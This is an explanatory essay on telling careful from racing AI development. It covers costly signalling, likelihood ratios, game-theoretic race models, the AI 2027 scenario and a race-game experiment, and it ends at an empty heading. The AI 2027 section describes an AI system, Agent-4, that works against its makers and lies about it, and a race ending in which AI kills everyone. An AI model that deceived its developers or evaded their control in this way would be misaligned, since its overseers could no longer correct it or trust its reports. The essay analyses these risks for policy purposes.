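# Careful or Racing? How to Tell Which Path AI Development Is On

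## The two paths and what makes a sign informative

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their managers decide how long to test a model before release and what to do when a test finds something alarming. Caution takes time, and rivals keep working in the meantime. Much of the argument about AI policy therefore depends on the factual question of whether developers set their pace by what they can show to be safe or by what they expect other labs to do next.

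On the *careful path*, developers go only as fast as they can show to be safe, even when a rival may gain from the delay. On the *competitive path*, their speed depends mainly on what rivals do, or on what they expect rivals to do. *Race dynamics* push developers along the competitive path, because each party speeds up or cuts safety work when it expects the others to. A lab that has no plan to hurry can therefore still set off a race if its rivals believe it will hurry.

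The two paths are ends of a scale, and a real developer will usually be somewhere between them. A lab might hold a model back for a month of extra tests, then skip the last week of them because a competitor has announced a launch. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, described a rule that would put a developer near the careful end. Under this rule, called an "if-then commitment", a developer whose model has a specified dangerous capability delays release or further development until specified protections are in place. A developer nearer the competitive end could adopt the same rule but add, openly or not, that it lapses once a rival has released something similar.

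The answer also depends on whose development is being judged. One company can be careful in an industry that is racing. A whole industry can be careful at home because the law requires it, while its government races another government. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes states as well as developers in its definition of competitive dynamics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that races between states are the harder problem. Regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom inside a country, but it does little between countries, and officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. No observed case supports this argument about officials yet, and governments' actual record is more mixed. Chatham House's *The US government’s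 latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied, and the same government feared losing its edge over China.

### What a developer wants and what its situation rewards

People who argue about whether a lab is really careful often mix up two questions: whether the people in charge want to proceed carefully, and what happens to them if they do.

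Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained how competition can lead companies to cut safety testing even when each would prefer that nobody did. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and each would rather come first than second. One of them moves money from safety testing into faster development. Its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut their own testing to catch up. Once they have all done so, they are roughly where they started in the race, but every system is riskier. This can happen even if no company is reckless, and formal race models produce the same result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence, finding that competition, as well as the participants' taste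 for risk, shaped their unsafe choices.

So a cautious developer under pressure can behave much like a careless one. Two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, concluded from their time on the company's board that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). They had fallen out with the chief executive, which is a reason for some caution, but their claim is about incentives and would hold even for a chief executive they trusted. Conversely, a firm whose managers care only about profit may test thoroughly if a failure would ruin it in court.

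Intentions are also weak evidence because outsiders can't see them. Rosenstock (2023) points out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that the people who write a company's ethics principles may be sincere, yet the document can still be useless for predicting what the company will do. The situation companies face is easier to inspect. Askell and colleagues list five features that make it easier for rivals to hold to good practice together: trust between them, large shared gains if they all cooperate, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if they all cut corners. Outsiders can judge most of these without knowing anyone's intentions.

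Competition can reward reliability, which is a good objection to treating rivalry as a bad sign. Customers avoid products that fail, courts award damages, and regulators punish the firms responsible. Drug companies compete hard to be first to market without racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because liability, regulation and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Being first is also not always worth much, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, rejects the idea that competition invariably lowers safety. Some people in the industry even speak of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy one another's precautions.

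The objection depends on conditions that AI only partly meets. Buyers can reward a safer model only if they can tell which one is safer, and even the makers of large neural networks have trouble telling. Many of the possible harms would fall on people who aren't customers. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the largest harms. Askell and colleagues wrote when almost no AI-specific regulation existed, and that has begun to change. Still, the objection succeeds against the crude inference. Labs have rivals on both paths, so the existence of rivals is little evidence of which path they are on. It is more useful to know whether a lab's safety work shrinks when a rival moves.

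### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most of what outsiders know about a lab comes from the lab itself. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker faces no penalty if it is false. "Safety is our first priority" is cheap talk because a racing lab can publish it as easily as a careful one. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want sufficiently similar things, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of the theory. Two labs that both fear an accident might have reason to believe each other, but a lab that wants to avoid regulation and a legislator deciding whether to regulate have much less reason to.

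The standard remedy is to look for *costly signals*, acts or promises that would hurt a party that did not mean them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Toner is a former OpenAI board member. They describe costly signals as statements or actions that would make the sender lose politically, reputationally or financially by backing down. This definition is a little narrow, because some of the losses they list fall on the sender either way. They list four kinds, which the political scientist Kai Quek had derived from two yes-or-no distinctions, whether the sender takes the loss now or later and whether the loss depends on what the sender does next.

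| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who backs down pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Continuing accounts of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes: a sender who follows through recovers some of it | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

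Tying hands is the kind closest to an ordinary promise. Keeping the promise costs the lab nothing, and the promise has force only if somebody would notice a breach and object. A sunk cost shows that the lab was willing to spend, but it doesn't change the lab's later incentives. A reducible cost does. A lab that has paid for interpretable models recovers some of the money if it proceeds carefully, because interpretability is most useful in careful work, but loses that return if it rushes. A single act often combines several kinds. Building a testing centre is a sunk cost, and staffing it for ten years adds installment costs. CSET's brief classified Anthropic's early decision to hold back its chatbot Claude as an installment cost because the company would forgo later revenue.

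*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) tested whether people find costly signals more believable in an experiment on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatens war over territory and sends a signal costing 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 for the no-cost signal, 2.99 for the low-cost one and 4.27 for the high-cost one. With tying hands, ratings also fell at the low cost and rose at the high cost. Installment costs did worst, as even the high-cost signal was not clearly more credible than the no-cost one. A low cost raised credibility only when costs were reducible, where average ratings climbed from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95 as the cost increased.

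These figures are limited evidence about AI labs. The participants were judging an imaginary country's threat of war, whereas a lab promises restraint, and the ratings measure what people believe, which may not be true. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% found even the free threat credible. Still, the flat stretch at the low end is suggestive. If it carries over to AI, a lab that spends a token sum on safety will be believed no more than one that issues a press release, unless the lab would get the money back by behaving well.

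Even a costly sign can be uninformative. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs are weak evidence of restraint here, because an aggressive state has at least as much to gain from looking restrained as a restrained state has. It would accept the costs, wait, and then do as it liked. The gains from powerful AI may also be so large that no penalty agreed today would matter once a state could claim them, and governments change their leaders and their aims. The same worries apply to companies in a milder form. A lab that expects to dominate an enormous market can afford to build a very good testing centre as cover.

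Rosenstock adds the opposite failure, in which a signal demands too much of honest developers. A well-meaning lab in a tight race may be unable to delay long enough to prove its good faith, and its failure to delay is then better evidence about the race than about the lab. Rosenstock therefore considers how hard a signal is to fake as well as how much the sender must give up. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows an agility that a slow gazelle does not have. Bright colouring is easier to copy, and harmless frogs do copy the poisonous ones. Few of the signals available to an AI lab are as hard to fake as the leap. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, recalls that Volkswagen misled people about something as measurable as car emissions. Brundage wants better signals because they would change the situation itself, since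 a developer can play safe more easily when it knows that others are doing so.

### How far one sign should move an observer

A costly signal is informative because a careful developer is more likely to send it than a racing one. The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. It is the probability of seeing a sign on the careful path divided by the probability of seeing the same sign on the competitive path. Treating the scale as two boxes for simplicity, the rule for updating is

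$$\frac{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{competitive}\mid\text{sign})}=\frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{competitive})}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{careful})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{competitive})}$$

Suppose an observer starts at even odds and then sees a lab delay a release. If such delays occur with probability 0.6 on the careful path and 0.3 on the competitive one, the ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 1, and the observer should now put 67% on the careful path. If the observer instead sees a safety statement, and these appear with probability 0.9 on the careful path and 0.8 on the competitive one, the ratio is 1.125 and the probability of the careful path rises only to 53%. The absence of a safety statement would be more informative. It has probability 0.1 on the careful path and 0.2 on the competitive one, so it would lower the probability of the careful path from 50% to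 33%.

These probabilities are illustrative, since there is no sample of careful and racing AI industries in which to count delays. The exercise makes an observer estimate how likely a delay would be on the racing path as well as on the careful one. A delay nearly always fits the careful path, but a racing company may also have reasons to delay. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus gives a sceptic's account of one delay, in which Anthropic called its Mythos model too dangerous to release, its valuation jumped, and two months later the model went on sale with some guardrails added. Anyone who finds that account plausible has reason to raise the 0.3 probability of a delay on the racing path.

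The ratio for a given sign can also drift towards 1 as people learn that showing it benefits them. MIT IDE's *Can costly signals fix hiring* describes how this happened on online freelance platforms that let workers state, for free, how many hours a week they had available. At first, workers who claimed plenty of time got more invitations and signed more contracts. Eventually 88.6% of workers claimed 30 hours or more, however busy they were, and those workers accepted invitations barely more often than the rest. If half of all workers had the time and all of them claimed it, then 77% of the busy workers must have claimed it too, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. Published safety policies could become less informative in the same way once customers and governments start to expect them.

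An observer can multiply the ratios of several signs together only if the signs are independent of each other on each path, and often they are not. Suppose a lab delays a release, tests for longer than usual and publishes a longer safety report, and the observer gives each sign a ratio of 2. Starting from even odds, multiplying gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, for the careful path. But perhaps a chip shortage caused the delay, the delay gave testers extra weeks, and the extra tests made the report longer. If any delay would have led to the other two signs on either path, they add no evidence and the probability should stay at 67%. The observer should therefore estimate the second sign's ratio given the first. If longer testing follows a delay with probability 0.9 on the careful path and 0.75 on the competitive one, its ratio is 1.2, and the two signs together raise the probability to 71%.

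Learning the common cause can even undo the first step. Chip shortages affect careful and racing labs alike, so an observer who learns that a shortage fully explains the delay should go back to 50%. Signs from different companies can also share a cause. If five labs publish safety policies in the same month because one government asked them to, those policies are closer to one sign than to five.

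## What models and scenarios say each path would look like

There are no past AI industries to study, so game theorists and scenario writers describe how developers might behave, then work out what would follow. If they do this well, an observer learns what to expect on each path before the evidence comes in.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest and simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also feel enmity $e$ toward each other, which runs from 0 (they don't care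 who succeeds) to 1 (they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster). When $\mu$ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by choosing less safety.

Suppose that none of the $n$ teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety $s$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

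$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

with $s$ never going above 1. So safety falls when there are more teams, when they dislike each other more, and when skill counts for less.

Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and $\mu=2$, the formulas give full safety and no risk if the teams know nothing about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk is 42%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. With five teams, the risks in these three cases are 60%, 67% and 67%.

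Both results have exceptions. When enmity and $\mu$ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own. More teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

The useful prediction for an observer is that a leader on the competitive path would cut back its precautions as its rivals catch up, whereas a leader on the careful path would maintain them.

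Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, added the length of the race as a factor. They simulated a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Unsafe developers work $s$ times as fast as safe ones but have a probability $p_r$ of losing everything they have gained. When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the whole group does better with safe development if $p_r>1-1/s$, but safe behaviour spreads by copying only if $p_r>1-1/(3s)$. For example, if cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and $p_r$ is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off safe. Below 33%, the group does better by taking the risk. In long races, where the prize is remote, safe developers and those who copy a rival's last move usually take over.

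Han and colleagues' model is therefore a reason to watch what labs believe about timing. If it is roughly right, corner-cutting should get worse as labs come to think the finish is close. Going fast is also sometimes the right thing for everybody, an important point that comes up again below.

### Gan's three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the trade-off in a model closer to the present industry. Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its growing stock of computing power, or compute, among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. Each lab chooses only how much to put into capability research, and a larger share means it finishes earlier.

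Going fast is dangerous here because safety knowledge takes time to build. The hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. A year of safety research at the 5% level cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage, although it also spends longer there.

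Labs hurry anyway, for two reasons besides ordinary impatience. First, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, so when one lab speeds up, its rivals bear two-thirds of the expected loss. Second, a head start improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% when all three are level.

Gan combines these into a hurdle. Let $V$ be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard still to come. A racing lab accepts the extra month only if

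$$V\ge Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, $r=0.25\%$, $\kappa=7.5\%$ and $\pi=0.5$, the hurdle is $0.75\%+7.5\%$, or about 8.3% a month. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. Together, the labs then take the whole hazard into account, and one of them wins the prize whatever pace they share, so it no longer rewards speed. The hurdle drops to $r$, or 0.25% a month. Racing labs demand 33 times as much safety for a month of delay as they would if they decided together.

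In the racing scenario, the labs put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06% and finish in 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is about 6%.

The 18 months, the 75% and the 50% in that comparison are inputs. The first two are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted $\kappa$ until racing labs chose the 50%. Only the common-rule figures are results, and they describe an industry that has almost stopped capability research. The labs' joint payoff leaves out customers and the public, so 69 months isn't an estimate of the best pace for society. If the common rule is allowed to delay the finish by at most a year, its best result is 30 months and a 47% probability of catastrophe.

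The 75% is also a high estimate. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025) gives the same number for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%, though those aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff. Gan reran the model with other inputs:

| Change to the inputs | Research share when racing | Catastrophe probability when racing | Catastrophe probability under a common rule |
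|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (assumed) | 75% (assumed) | 5.8% |
| Two labs | 11% | 53% | 5.8% |
| Four labs | 95% | 81% | 5.8% |
| Head start helps half as much | 8% | 49% | 5.8% |
| Every lab puts 25% of compute into safety | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, same value of a head start | 33% | 66% | 3.8% |
| Full-speed catastrophe probability of 25% | 50% (assumed) | 25% (assumed) | 3.8% |

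Racing is more dangerous than the common rule in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely, falling from 69 percentage points to 21 in the last row. The share of the gap that Gan attributes to the prize contest also varies, depending on the order in which the causes are removed. At the 75% level, removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard its own research adds. At the 25% level, the figures are 69% and 20%. All these results depend on safety research working. If it taught the labs nothing, delay would only add months of exposure, and labs would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

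When one lab cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. So if a lab pauses and its competitors carry on much as before, that is poor evidence that the pause was insincere, because competitors in a racing industry could respond the same way to a sincere one.

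Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and every lab gains as much as before from going faster. Audits can still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work, but labs would undo some of that reduction by raising their research share, which reaches 75% in the case where they put 25% of their compute into safety. The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that the Accord leaves research shares alone. Gan's model does not include the possibility that an auditor's findings could slow development by leading a board to hold back an AI model.

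In Gan's model, the only other thing that slows labs is open publication. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would settle at the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When rivals hold back without a rule

The labs in Gan's model choose one research share at the start and stick to it, so they can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment and asked when they would choose *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models without necessarily stopping it. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate $g$, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible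 only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which they summarise in a single effective hazard $\lambda$:

- If $\lambda<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race, and permanent pacing from a level start is not an equilibrium.
- If $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
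- If $\lambda>(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In one of the paper's examples, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=1/2$, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace, and they would keep pacing if each expected the other to. But against a rival that always races, a leader that slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while one that races straight away earns 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of 1.5%. Two industries with identical technology and risks could therefore end up on different paths because their firms expect different things of each other.

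Pacing can also look like racing in this model, because the firm that is behind develops AI at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits. The laggard's speed therefore does not by itself show that a race is on. How the leader uses its lead is more informative.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm can observe its rival's capability only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys. A firm that cheats on pacing can build up a lead before anyone notices, and the longer the lag, the more it gains. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough, but firms can tolerate a longer lag when the technology is more dangerous. With the profit numbers above and a constant hazard above the threshold, their formulas imply that the longest tolerable lag grows about sevenfold when the hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that *embedded evaluators*,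 outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowing about rivals makes things worse. The results differ because the firms can do different things with the knowledge. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams make one choice and have no agreement to protect, so a leader can use the information only to judge how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. When firms can respond to each other over time, they can also use it to punish cheating, and the prospect of punishment deters them from cheating. Transparency is therefore a better sign when labs have some understanding for it to protect, since a public leaderboard on its own may just make the leader nervous about losing its lead.

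*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it to speed, which raises the danger. Gan reaches a similar result with a model in which each added lab brings its own compute. If each added lab also brings its own hazard, research shares can fall as the industry grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

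Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which companies keep racing even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an account from the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A chief executive who talks about extinction and then spends billions on the next model may therefore be sincere. Calls for regulation are also ambiguous, since rules that bind everyone would relieve each firm of pressure from its rivals.

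Unilateral restraint looks more promising in the same account than in Gan's model. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way. In both models, though, rivals must believe the commitment will last.

### Scenarios that name the turning point

A scenario is less general than a model of the forces involved, but it describes events an observer can look for. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, an AI system that is better at AI research than any human. Tests then suggest that Agent-4 is working against its makers, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months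 behind. Someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to carry on.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, shuts Agent-4 down after they prove that it lied, and goes back to older models. Its next model, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but people can read its reasoning. In the race ending, according to *AI 2027*'s summary, OpenBrain keeps building stronger systems. The government deploys them throughout the military because they do well on tests and China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone.

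The scenario's two endings differ in whether OpenBrain withdraws a suspect model, whether it accepts a weaker replacement because people can understand it, and whether outsiders get access to check. The endings split at a committee vote, which would have been tied if one member had voted the other way. Everything before the vote is the same in both, including OpenBrain's releases, security upgrades and reassurances to the government, so these events have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and don't help predict which ending will follow.

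Almost all of this happens out of public view. The authors expect public knowledge to lag months behind what companies have internally, and they expect that lag to matter much more once AI is doing the research. In their scenario, the public finds out through a leak.

The slowdown ending also mixes the two paths, because OpenBrain becomes more careful while its government continues to compete. OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and to protect its position the President effectively shuts down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a mutual halt, verified either by inspectors who check that chips are switched off or by hardware that reports what the chips are doing, but the talks achieve nothing. AI 2027 doesn't recommend this ending, but presents it as the most likely way for humans to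 stay in control from that starting point.

Their later plans do make recommendations. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in 2026. Lifland, who works there, explains when its plans apply in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under Plan A, which Lifland favors, the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a proposal with the same core, a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps a decade. Plan B applies only if negotiations fail and China's leaders seem determined to race. American developers would then resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States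 tried to slow China down.

An outsider could see whether a pause happens, whether the two governments sign an agreement, and whether inspectors get access. The choice between the plans depends on whether China is determined to race, which is much harder to judge. Speed can also be a misleading test, because a developer following Plan B might look admirably slow even though its speed would still depend on a rival's.

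### What the models take for granted

None of these models can show that a race exists. Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. assume a large reward for coming first and then work out how firms behave. Gan chose a 50% research share as the outcome of racing and fitted the prize contest to produce it, so the fit is not evidence that such a contest drives real labs. Fudenberg and Koh are a partial exception, because they assume that firms are rivals but derive whether they race.

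If the risk is low enough, AI development could look the same with or without a race. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 5%, at the bottom of the survey medians, Gan's formulas imply that even labs under a common rule would put about a quarter of their compute into capability research and finish in roughly 22 months. That is close to the 18 months Gan assumes for racing labs. When the probability is below about 11.8%, rivals would also hurry without a prize, because impatience and the harm they don't have to bear are enough to push them past the 50% share. Han and colleagues similarly find that going fast is best for everybody in their low-risk zone.

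Speed alone is therefore a poor sign of racing. It is more informative when compared with how dangerous the lab believes its work to be. A lab that thinks, rightly or wrongly, that the risk is tiny could move fast even without rivals. If a lab puts the risk at 25% and moves just as fast, competition probably helps explain why.

The scenarios may also be wrong about China. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government starts combining the country's AI research into a single national effort in the middle of 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a widespread belief in the United States that the two countries are already racing, and quotes a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project. According to the paper, however, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States may be racing alone. The belief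 could still lead to a race between the two, because in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, expectations determine which path firms take.

For the updating rule, models and scenarios help an observer estimate how probable a sign is on each path, but not the starting odds. The table lists what each model or scenario predicts.

| Source | Careful path | Competitive path | Can outsiders see it? |
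|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader keeps its precautions when a rival gets close | The leader cuts precautions as the gap narrows | Partly: released models show the gap, but much safety work is internal |
| Han and colleagues | Precautions hold up when labs think the finish is near | Corner-cutting spreads as labs copy whoever is ahead | Partly, where labs publish their practices and forecasts |
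| Gan | All labs cut the share of compute they give to capability research | The share stays high, and rivals respond only partly when one lab slows | Only if labs disclose how they divide their compute |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The leader waits for safety work and for the laggard | The leader uses its lead to go further ahead | Yes for released models; for internal ones, late or through embedded evaluators |
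| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rivals slow down after one firm makes a credible commitment | Resources move from safety to speed as firms enter | The number of firms, yes; the division of resources, rarely |
| *AI 2027* | The company withdraws a suspect model and accepts a weaker one that people can understand | The suspect model stays in use and spreads through government | Mostly through leaks, until the model is in wide use |
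| Lifland, on the plans in *AI 2040* | A pause, then a slowdown that both governments can verify | No deal, and a pace that depends on China's | A deal and inspections, yes; the reason for a slow pace, no |

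## Experiments with people playing race games

Formal models show what a developer would do if it consistently pursued its interests. Researchers can test part of this by having people play a small race game for money. Elias Fernández Domingos ran such an experiment with The Anh Han, who was lead author on the 2019 simulations of corner-cutting described above. They published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

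### What one shortcut is worth

The researchers recruited people on Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and paired them at random. Each person ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth and each later round it ended with probability 0.2, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

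The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Choosing Unsafe more often raised the risk that a winner, or either company in a tie, would lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability was the share of rounds in which that company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With the 60% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of ending with nothing. A company that lost the race always kept its round-by-round pay.

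The table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds, the average length, with the 60% cap.

| Company A | Company B | Final steps | A's expected points | B's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 9 and 9 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Safe | 9.5 and 9 | 103 | 8.6 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Safe, then copies A's last move | 9.5 and 9.5 | 56 | 56 |
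| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 13.5 and 9 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 13.5 and 13.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 |

If one company chooses Unsafe for a single round and its rival doesn't respond, it wins the race at a risk of less than 7% and the rival ends up with almost nothing. The rival can get back to a tie by choosing Unsafe for one round too, and has to do so soon because the race may end at any moment. But if both companies keep choosing Unsafe, each can expect less than half of what two Safe companies would earn. This conflict doesn't arise with the 10% cap, because two companies that always choose Unsafe expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two that always choose Safe.

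### What the players did

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. They had expected people to play more safely with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect how they played. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but these choices did not predict who would play Unsafe.

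The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that people take more shortcuts when the risk is much lower, because the three groups played at different times and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% and 43% of the others. The groups did not differ significantly in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other factors.

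The remaining results come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as confirmed findings. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.640). Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

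Part of this association may arise because some pairs contain two aggressive players who would both choose Unsafe often whatever the other did. In a second regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3. But that regression may miss some real reactions, because two players who provoke each other early will both look aggressive afterwards. People therefore seem to respond to a rival's shortcut, but the strength of the response is uncertain.

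The claim in the paper's title has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). That regression controls for the player's first move, and without this control the effect is smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

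The game's rules may explain some of the effect of falling behind. A player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe for the higher pay without facing the setback, whereas a real lab in last place can still cause an accident.

### What two pounds and one rival leave out

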